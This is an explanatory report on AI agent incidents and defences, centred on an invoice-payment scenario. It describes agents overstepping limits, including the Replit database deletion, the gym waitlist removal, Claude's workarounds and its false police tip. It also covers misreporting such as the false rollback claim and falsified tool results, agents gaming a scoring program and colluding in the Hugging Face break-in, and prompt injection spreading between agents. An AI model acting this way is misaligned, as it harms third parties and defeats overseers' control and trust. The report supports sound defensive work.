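In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By Lemkin's account, the project was under a code freeze, and the agent had instructions to change nothing without permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and recovered the data.

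When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked after some database queries came back empty. A model's later description of its own motives is weak evidence of what caused the action. The empty results are a better clue, since the agent apparently treated them as a fault and took destructive action to repair it.

A content filter would have let the database command through because it contained no abuse, personal data or suspicious instructions. Developers run such commands all the time on test databases. This one was harmful because the database was live and a freeze was in force, neither of which appeared in the command. The filter would also have let through the false statement about the rollback, since it cannot check whether a backup works.

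Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company said it would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss but not change anything.

### The gym class in Melbourne

In August 2026, Andrew Bird, who works for an Australian AI company, described what happened after asking an agent for a place in a popular gym class. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, and used Claude as its model. According to *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026), the agent found a flaw in the gym's software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from a waiting list, which Bird had not asked it to do.

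Demir (2026) reports for Turkey's Anadolu Agency, in *Avustralya'da yapay zeka, kullanıcısını spor dersine kaydetmek için başka birini listeden sildi*, that that person was ahead of Bird in the queue for an earlier class. The agent explained that it had been testing its capabilities and that it could not put the person back on the list. It seems to have discovered only after the removal that it had no way to reverse it.

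The agent's messages gave little cause for alarm. *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes the agent's apology as "sorry about that", and *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot* (Tidy, 2026) quotes Bird's remark that the tone made the episode "more surreal". A filter on the conversation would have processed a request for a pilates class and some friendly replies. A filter on the tool calls would have processed messages to a booking system, where a request to remove a stranger from a list probably looks much like a request to remove oneself. The gym's system should have checked whose place was being removed.

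Jungco (2026), in *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API*, locates the flaw in the gym's API, the interface that lets other programs use its booking system. Sharma calls the case Australia's first known autonomous cyber attack. That is a strong label for the loss of one place in a queue, but the agent did use a security flaw against someone who had no part in the task. The gym would have had good reason to complain if a customer had done the same by hand.

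### Anthropic's unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published examples of unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and the company's own internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
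- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

In the shortened-link example, creating a short link and opening it were both ordinary steps, but together they got Claude past a deliberate limit. A filter checking the web address would have found nothing in its wording to show that the page behind it was restricted.

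Anthropic says most of the behaviours are forms of "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. It judges that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. Some involved websites run by US federal, state and local agencies.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, submitted a false tip about a murder. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form saying that it might have information about one of them. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

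This case does not fit the description of persistence very well, because Claude seems to have faced no obstacle. It did the task as instructed, which on that page meant giving false information to the police.

A filter would have had only a short message to check, offering help with a murder case. Blocking messages that mention murder would also block every genuine tip. The message was harmful because it was false and the form was real, and neither fact can be determined from the wording. The site's own spam check, which Anthropic did not control, was the protection that worked.

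Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the submission, and until then the police did not know about it. The delay is the main complaint in Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). Someone who reads a bad summary can notice the mistake the same day, but in this case the person who might have noticed worked for a different organisation and never received the message.

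### Poor instructions, excess permission or the model?

For each possible cause of such an incident, it is useful to ask whether changing that cause alone would probably have prevented the harm. This is more useful than picking one cause, usually a careless user or a rogue model, as people who discuss these incidents often do.

| Case | Better instructions | Narrower permissions | Different model behaviour |
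|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Probably not; the agent already had an order to change nothing | Yes; no write access to the live database | Yes; stopping to ask about the empty results |
| Gym | Perhaps, if Bird had foreseen the problem | Yes, but mainly by the gym, whose system allowed the removal | Yes; reporting that the class was full |
| False police tip | Probably; an order not to submit forms on live sites | Yes; no means of submitting forms on live sites | Yes; skipping the page |

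Instructions are the least reliable of the three. Lemkin gave explicit instructions, and they failed. In another case from Anthropic's report, Claude submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Bird's request was normal, and users shouldn't have to tell an assistant not to remove strangers from a waiting list.

Narrower permissions would have prevented the harm in all three cases, whatever the model did. But the person who deploys the agent does not always control those permissions. Bird could have limited the agent to looking up classes or required it to ask before changing anything, but could not have repaired the gym's software.

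The model's behaviour contributed each time, and developers can improve it. Anthropic says it is modifying its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. Of these remedies, only a better-behaved model could help on a badly secured website that nobody had anticipated. But a company should not treat the model as the only cause, because then it will wait for the next version and leave the permissions unchanged.

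Sometimes a model has false information about its environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The false instructions and accidental access both contributed, which makes it harder to say how much the model's behaviour was to blame. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access when it tested Claude Mythos 5. This was its standard practice for such tests at the time, but it has since stopped doing so.

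### Why incident reports give no rate

These cases show that such failures happen and which protections missed them, but not how often agents fail. Calculating a rate requires a count of all comparable runs, including those in which nothing went wrong. Nobody has published how many people gave Replit's agent access to a live database in July 2025, or how many have sent OpenClaw to book a class.

Even a very large number of transcripts may not show how often such incidents happen. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts the search had missed, from tests that turned out to have internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious. Three incidents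 in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. These rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, mainly because most of the added transcripts came from work in which this kind of break-in was unlikely.

Reported incidents are also a biased sample. Bird found out because the agent described what it had done, and Lemkin because the data was gone. If an agent pays the wrong supplier without any obvious sign of a mistake, people may have no reason to check. As with vulnerability catalogues, the number of reported incidents depends on how hard companies look and how much they disclose.

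Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran Mythos 5 on a security challenge 43 times, and that in nine of those runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, if the runs were independent. The task was to break into a simulated network, and the Institute ran the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models, so the result is almost no help in estimating how often an agent that pays invoices would take unsanctioned actions. To estimate that rate, a company would have to count its own agent's runs and check a random sample of them in full, including runs that raised no alarm.

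## What changes when several agents work together?

A company can review one agent's run by reading a single trajectory. At stage C of the supplier example, the orchestrating, reading, checking and paying agents each keep a separate record of a small part of the job and depend on messages from the others for the rest. This split helps because the agent that reads strangers' emails no longer needs access to the bank account, but the messages between agents create new problems.

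### How a stranger's email becomes an internal message

Suppose a thief emails new bank details for a supplier. In stage B, the email enters the agent's history with a marker showing that it came from outside. In stage C, only the reading agent receives it. That agent reports to the orchestrating agent that the supplier has changed banks, and the software labels the report as a message from the reading agent. The orchestrating agent then tells the paying agent to use the new account. Nothing in this request shows that a stranger supplied the account number. The email doesn't need a hidden instruction, because an accurate summary of a false email has the same effect.

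*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the more hostile version. Agents lower in a hierarchy usually carry out an orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently. An attacker who controls a minor agent can also send instructions upwards or sideways in that agent's normal messages, without needing access to the channels between agents. In one experiment cited by the survey, a single altered image spread from one agent to more than a million others. A finance department would not have that many agents in contact with each other, but in stage C the instruction only has to pass through two.

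A content filter at the user's end checks the company's opening instruction and the final report. In between, the orchestrating agent sends at least one request to each of the other three agents and gets their replies, so the filter checks only two of at least eight messages. The company could also filter the internal messages, which would catch some crude attacks. But the filter would probably let through a false message such as "invoice verified, pay £4,200 to the new account", since an agent would write the same thing about a genuine invoice.

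### Who authorised the payment?

Suppose the clerk asks the orchestrating agent to pay existing suppliers, up to £5,000 each. The request that reaches the paying agent contains an invoice number, an amount and an account. The clerk's two conditions are missing unless the software carries them along. Ideally, a payment would go through only if everyone in the chain had the authority to make it:

permitted payments = clerk's ∩ orchestrating agent's ∩ paying agent's

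The symbol ∩ means that a payment must be on all three lists. An accounting system that receives only the paying agent's login can check the payment against only the last list. This is the confused deputy problem with a longer chain, and an out-of-date permission anywhere in the chain makes it worse.

Human approval does not necessarily help. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes approval screens that show the first agent's general purpose but not that a second agent will call a payment service and a third will change a financial database. A clerk who approves "process today's invoices" has not seen any account numbers. If the company instead asks for approval at every step, five agents may produce five requests for what the clerk regards as one job, adding to the problem of approvals that nobody reads. Nguyen and colleagues built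 their list of threats with generative AI's help and had an expert review it. The list is useful as a catalogue of what could go wrong, but it does not measure how often these things happen.

### Mistakes, shared notes and scattered records

An accidental error can pass between agents in the same way as a false email. If the reading agent reports the wrong supplier number, the checking agent looks up the wrong contract, finds that the amount is within its terms, and reports the invoice as verified. Nguyen and colleagues describe this pattern, in which one agent extracts a value incorrectly and the next treats it as valid. A single agent can make the same mistake, but it still has the email in its history and may detect the mismatch later, whereas the paying agent never received the email.

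Suppose each of three agents passes on correct information 98% of the time, their errors are independent, and no agent catches another's. Then about 94% of the invoices (0.98³) come through correctly. A checking agent could lower the error rate if it checked the original email, but not if it read only the summary.

False information can also spread through shared memory. In stage B, an agent could write a false note and be misled by it weeks later. In stage C, the agents may all use one store of notes, so the paying agent can act on something the reading agent wrote. If a company deliberately kept the paying agent away from outside text, the shared store undoes that separation.

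The separate records also make it hard to find out why a payment went wrong. The paying agent's log shows an instruction from the orchestrating agent. The orchestrating agent's log shows a verified invoice, and the checking agent's log shows a matching contract. Each step looks reasonable given what that agent had received. Tracing the account number back to an email requires putting four logs together in the right order, which may be impossible if the messages do not identify the original request.

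### Do models accept from another agent what they refuse from a user?

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models the same kind of harmful instruction, which would make an agent run malicious software on its own computer. Seventeen models complied when a user typed the instruction, 15 when the agent found it in a document, and all 18 when another agent passed it on.

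Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but their results give this only limited support. One model refused the user and then obeyed another agent, and three resisted the document but not the agent. The study counts models rather than attempts, so it cannot show how much more often an agent's request succeeds. These models date from July 2025 or earlier, and newer ones resist injection better. The test does show that messages from other agents got no more scrutiny than messages from users, so a company that filters only users' messages leaves its system open to attack through messages between agents.

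The rule for acting on agents' proposals can matter more than how much any one agent trusts another. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, attacked agents that ran on OpenClaw, the program behind the gym booking. With one agent, the probability of a compromise was 0.24. With seven agents, and a rule that the system carries out an action if any one of them proposes it, the probability rose to 0.86. The models were no weaker than before. If seven agents each fail independently with probability 0.24, the chance that at least one fails is

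1 − (1 − 0.24)^7 ≈ 0.85,

which is almost exactly what they measured. A company that lets any of its agents start a payment is in the same position, and each extra agent adds to the risk. Defensive controls, including a policy check and a filter on execution, reduced the probability of compromise by only 0.10.

### Who looks after the whole job?

A team can also neglect a problem that a single agent would have handled, even when nobody attacks the team and every message is accurate. In people, social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. A bystander at an emergency is less likely to help when others are present. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents behave similarly.

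In one experiment, a single agent and a team of a project manager and eight coders each attempted the same programming tasks. All the agents ran on the same Claude model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the coders could not message each other. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

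No program could meet both the 95% target and the cost limit. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them, which alone brought the average cost to $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much to favour safety over cost, and the researchers compared those decisions over about 30 runs of each arrangement.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17, so more capable models did not consistently make worse teams. A company therefore cannot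 predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another job.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Pooled across models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the work and to ignore problems elsewhere or leave them to others.

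This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility in the sepsis task, though not conclusive. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. Companies also often want agents to keep to their assigned work, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work whenever it finds a problem creates risks too. But at stage C, the checking agent could notice a new bank account and do nothing because its task is to compare amounts with contracts.

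The researchers then tried several remedies. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of sepsis cases each arrangement caught compared with the ordinary team, pooled across models.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Safety lead and written safety document | 32 |
| Safety lead alone | 26 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24 |
| Written safety document alone | 15 |
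| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |

One of the eight coders served as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. The document did not make the agents test more or find more problems, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious. Only teams with both the safety lead and the document reliably returned to the single agent's level. In the news task, these teams came within a few points of that level for every model except Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained.

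Reviews didn't reliably close the gap, whether they came from separate reviewers, other coders, or the manager, and even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably work either, nor did requiring them to report concerns to the manager. A company that adds a second agent to review the first agent's payments should therefore not assume that this makes the payments safer. Unlike a reviewer, the lead was responsible for the overall result and could change it.

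### Agents that serve different people

At stage C, all the agents work for the same department. Each department could instead have its own agent, with all of them drawing on one monthly payment limit. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied arrangements like this in 77 scenarios, where agents for different users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for releasing software. It compared each team with a single coordinator that served every user.

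The teams generally did worse than the coordinator. In the computing scenarios, where agents had to decide which jobs mattered most, Claude Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible value and the coordinator achieved 64%. In the software queue, the figures were 81% and 92%. For group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did.

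As the computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or reduced other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so a company that measured only total output would have rewarded the behaviour.

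In the group orders, an agent could act before reading a message it had been sent. In 94% to 99% of runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the user's request, but the request had reached that agent's working text in only 47% to 67%. The final order matched the request 56% to 68% of the time when the request had reached the working text, compared with 19% to 36% when it had not. At stage C, a warning that an invoice is fake could also arrive after the paying agent has decided but before anyone looks at the log.

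A simple technical check helped with this by blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with the check, the request survived in 73% of Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% when they reran the orders unchanged. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference, at 47%. In the computing scenarios, however, a lead improved results at every team size. A lead therefore helped where nobody was setting priorities, but not where messages arrived too late.

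These scenarios measure how well agents share things, which is not quite the same as safety. The agents also made claims about people that their information did not support, in 58% of Opus 5 team runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs on group orders. Opus 5 judged which claims were unsupported, including those made by its own teams, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones. They also did not establish that these claims caused the poor results.

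### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Nobody had put these agents in a team. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers 7 to 13 July.

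OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Each ran in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI meant them to have no contact with each other or with the internet. But the sandboxes shared a service for installing software, and some agents found they could use it to leave messages. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them later joined the attack.

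OpenAI had assumed that agents in separate sandboxes were isolated from one another, and it had some warning that this was wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team had noticed an agent using such a message board in late May. When the shared service failed in early July, the leaders handling the problem did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the old messages. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were communicating again the next day.

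The agents' written reasoning gives some evidence of their motives. Many of their tasks were impossible, though the test's creators had not intended this. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR analysed 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 sought information about the scoring program or access to it, while 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned a wish to help the others. An AI model sorted the agents' reasons, and METR did not have time to check the results closely.

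The attack also stemmed from a mistaken belief that had spread among the agents. They had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but some had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got the answers. Agents repeated this to newcomers, and hundreds of agents worked for days to get around the supposed check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers at the start and passed.

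Messages from other agents also weakened individual agents' restraint. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A different agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did.

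Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left. In one case, an agent asked the others for consent before emailing the owner of a private dataset, and another agent vetoed the idea. These refusals are encouraging, but they did not stop the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

The incident also shows how delegation obscures who decided what. While it was active, one agent wrote about 10% of the assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts of them to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that began with that agent. Anyone on the board could also post under any name, and on 13 July one agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically,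 but METR found one agent that seems to have acted on a signature without verifying it. The board had an open message channel and weak authentication, which Dehghantanha lists as the typical preconditions for attacks on multi-agent systems.

The investigators could not fully trust the records, because at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scoring program rather than people. METR had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR says the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of the agents' motives.

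### How much does the test resemble a business?

The agents involved in the break-in ran under conditions that differed from ordinary customer use in several ways. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Their task was to exploit software, many had enough computing budget to run for days, and OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that the standard ChatGPT set-up and system prompt could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. It also says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

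Given these differences, four invoice agents are very unlikely to do anything similar, and the figure of 700 attackers is not a useful forecast for an office. The hundredfold reduction comes from the developer's own test, but even a much smaller reduction would matter.

The mistake about isolation is easier to repeat. A company might consider its reading and paying agents isolated because they have separate logins, although both can write to the same folder, calendar or customer database. Businesses also set impossible tasks by accident, such as telling an agent to match every invoice to a contract when some contracts are missing. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began because it had trained its models to work together on other tasks. Developers sell the ability to work together as a feature, so ordinary products may have the same tendency. A review of stage C should therefore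 list everything that two agents can both write to and read, whether or not anyone intended it as a channel.

### When is a group safer than one agent?

Finance departments have long divided work for safety, often having one person add a supplier and another approve the payment, so that a thief has to deceive two people. A single agent with all the permissions and the whole conversation lacks this barrier, but dividing the work between agents can provide it. If the agent that reads email cannot pay, and the agent that pays accepts only a supplier number and an amount and takes the account from a protected record, malicious instructions in an email can do far less harm.

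In some experiments, groups did better. Srinivasan and colleagues had teams write consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients such as a predatory lender. With Opus 4.1, an ordinary team's proposals scored worse on ethics than a single agent's, but a team with an independent ethics lead scored better. In the clinic scenarios of Paliskara and colleagues, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%. The coordinator reached 84% without those instructions. The comparison is slightly unfair because the coordinator might also have improved with them, but the team's improvement shows that its poor result was not inevitable.

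Voting could reverse the result of the OpenClaw calculation. Jamshidi and colleagues define a stricter rule under which the system acts only if a majority of agents propose the action. If seven agents each fail independently 24% of the time, the chance that at least four fail is about 6%, well below the risk with one agent. But if they all fail on the same emails, the risk stays at 24%. Agents that run on the same model and read the same summary are likely to be closer to the second case. A useful checker therefore needs access to the original email or contract and the power to stop the payment, and it should preferably use a different model or ordinary code.

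The evidence for such defences is weaker than the evidence on attacks against tools. Researchers have built working exploits for tool flaws, and vendors have confirmed many of these flaws and published fixes. The defences for teams come from a few simulations. Srinivasan's and Paliskara's groups tested theirs only on Claude models, and neither put an attacker inside the team. Nobody has yet shown that a safety lead would detect a forged report from the reading agent, and a lead that received only that report would have little evidence of the forgery.

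## Which protections check the action itself, and how well do they work?

Suppose a thief poses as one of the company's suppliers and emails an invoice for £4,200 with new bank details. The agent at stage B reads the email and writes a request to pay the new account. A content filter and refusal training would probably both let this through, so whether the money leaves depends on the software that receives the request.

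That software could stop every theft by refusing every payment, so a useful test has to measure completed tasks as well as successful attacks. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives agents tasks with email, banking, travel and messaging tools, and plants an attacker's instructions in some of the tool results. According to *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), the benchmark's utility score is the share of users' tasks that the agent completes, and its attack success rate is the share of cases in which the planted instructions achieve the attacker's goal.

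### Fewer permissions and shorter-lived credentials

Least privilege restricts the agent before it starts work. The company can remove permissions that the invoice agent doesn't need, such as editing suppliers' bank details, and it can also narrow the payment tool. If the tool accepts only a supplier number and an invoice number, the accounting system takes the bank account from the supplier's record, and the agent can't enter the thief's account number. The thief would have to get the record changed, and the company can reserve that job for a clerk who phones the supplier on the number already on file. The agent then can't handle genuine changes of bank either.

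Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, gives similar advice from experience in *Zero risk isn't the job*. An administrator can remove individual actions from a connector, so an agent can draft emails but not send them, or search records but not delete them. Clinton warns that agents with a browser or a command line are harder to limit this way, because they may be able to delete the same record by another route.

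Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen login is useful, so a token that expires after ten minutes is of little use to someone who finds it in a log the next day. In remote sessions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the tokens for connectors never enter the agent's working environment. A separate program adds them to each outgoing request. An injected instruction therefore can't make the agent reveal a token, but it can still make the agent use one, so the £4,200 request would go through with valid credentials.

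*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 arrangements of 13 defences on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of the most successful combined Tool Filter, which leaves the agent only the tools that seem relevant to the user's request, with markers around outside text. Attack success fell from 13.3% to 0.4%, while task completion fell only from 80% to 77.5%. The agent also used 40% fewer tokens. On two other models, however, the same pair reduced task completion by 15 percentage points.

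Tool Filter chooses the tools at the start, which works badly when a task changes along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks that all require the agent to revise its plan, for example because a website emails it a one-time passcode. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need such replanning. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the AgentDyn tasks without Tool Filter but only 8.3% with it, because the filter had removed tools that became necessary later. A finance department that knows its own process could probably write a better tool list by hand, but would still have to update it when the process changed.

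### An authorisation check on every call

An authorisation check is software outside the model that pauses each tool call and looks up who the agent is acting for, what the call would do and the current state of the records. It then applies the company's rules and allows the call, refuses it or refers it to a person. If it allows the call, it must run exactly the version it checked. It should also fail closed, meaning that no call runs if the check breaks down.

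For payments, the company might require that:

- the invoice is unpaid and the amount matches it
- the account matches the supplier's record
- nobody, including the agent, has changed that record during the same run.

The second rule stops the £4,200 payment, and the third stops it even if the agent updates the record first. The accounting system can also give each invoice a single payment reference and reject a second request with the same reference, so an agent that retries after a timeout doesn't pay twice.

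Some rules depend on where information came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send only summary totals to an auditor. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies raw invoice rows into a report. When it later asks to send the report to the auditor, the tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so a check on the call alone would let it through.

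Their monitor therefore records the ancestry of every file. If the agent writes a file z′ after reading inputs z₁ to z_k, then the ancestry L of the new file includes everything in the ancestry of its inputs:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(z_k)

The report inherits the label "raw invoice rows" even if the agent used only part of the data. Before each important action, the monitor returns one of three verdicts: *unknown* if the record of origins is incomplete, *violation* if the action's effect would break the user's stated limits, and *allowed* otherwise. In tests, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked both violations and unknowns, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

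Rules cannot foresee every harmful use of a permitted tool, such as the gym agent's removal of a stranger from a waiting list. The company can partly avoid this problem by listing what the agent may do and holding everything else for a person to approve, so that an unforeseen action causes a delay instead of harm. But such a list doesn't stop harm that looks exactly like permitted work. A dishonest supplier's bill for goods that never arrived would satisfy all three payment rules, just as it would if a clerk applied them.

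*Only What You've Signed up For* reports no successful attacks against its design, CoDA, even when attackers adapted to it. That result assumes a perfect set of rules for each task. It is good evidence that software can enforce rules reliably, but a company still has to write those rules.

Some designs therefore have a model judge each action as it comes up. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent predict, at each step, which tools it will probably need next. If the agent then calls a different tool, ActGuard hides passages of outside text one at a time and measures how much less likely the call becomes. If the agent calls an expected tool, ActGuard traces the call's arguments back to the text they came from. A second model decides which suspicious passages are malicious, and ActGuard removes only those and lets the agent try again. Wang and colleagues report that attacks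 succeed about as rarely as they do against the best existing defences, and that task completion stays close to normal.

ActGuard could trace the £4,200 request's account number to the email. The second model would then have to judge whether ordinary-looking bank details are malicious, with no better basis than the agent had. The fixed rule does better here because it only checks whether the account matches the record. Blocking does not seem to make models attempt fewer forbidden calls, so the rule must run on every call.

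### Isolation of files and network

Isolation limits what an agent can reach when other protections fail. The agent runs in a sandbox that contains only the files for its task. All its network traffic passes through a proxy, a program that connects only to addresses on an approved list. The agent cannot reconfigure the proxy. Clinton calls this list the strongest control against prompt injection, because an attacker who has taken over the agent still needs somewhere to send stolen data.

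This kind of control does not depend on recognising an attack's wording. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that an injected instruction can take any form, but the agent still has to start a program or open a connection to carry it out. The operating system can check for those actions.

If the thief's email had told the agent to upload the company's contracts to an unknown website, the proxy would have blocked it. It would not stop the £4,200 payment, because the accounting system has to be on the approved list. Approved services can also pass data on. In EchoLeak, the stolen information left through a Microsoft Teams address that the browser policy allowed. The company therefore has to consider both who owns each approved service and what it will forward.

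Isolation also takes away useful functions. An agent without web access can't collect an invoice from a supplier's portal, and somebody has to approve each new portal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance for this reason. This upkeep is easiest to justify where a mistake would be hard to repair. After its agent deleted a customer's data, Replit planned to separate development databases from live ones, a form of isolation that inconveniences developers very little.

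### Keeping outside text away from the plan

CaMeL, a design published in 2025, tries to stop untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions at all. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models, one that plans and one that reads. For the invoice job, it would work like this:

1. A planning model reads the clerk's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the emails. It writes a short program: take the invoice number, amount and account from each email, look up the contract, and pay.
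2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and fills in those values.
3. Ordinary code runs the program and labels each value with its origin and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the code checks the labels against the company's policies and allows or blocks the call.

A hidden instruction to forward the contracts to a stranger would fail, because the program contains no such step and the model that reads the email cannot add one. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection that reaches the reading model can only alter the value of a variable. The account number for the payment is one such value, so an injection could set it to the thief's. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what the policies are for. CaMeL blocks the £4,200 payment if a policy requires the account to come from the supplier's record, but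 otherwise it follows its plan correctly and pays the thief.

False information can also affect which part of a plan the agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a screen. The planner can't look at the screen, so it writes branches in advance, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. An attacker can then disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice to get the agent to click on it, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering.

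At stage C, an attack can succeed even when each agent has its own copy of CaMeL. The orchestrating agent may put text from an email into its message to the paying agent, whose planner treats that message as a trusted request. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* by planting an instruction in a database of job applicants. Three agents, each protected by CaMeL, then together emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

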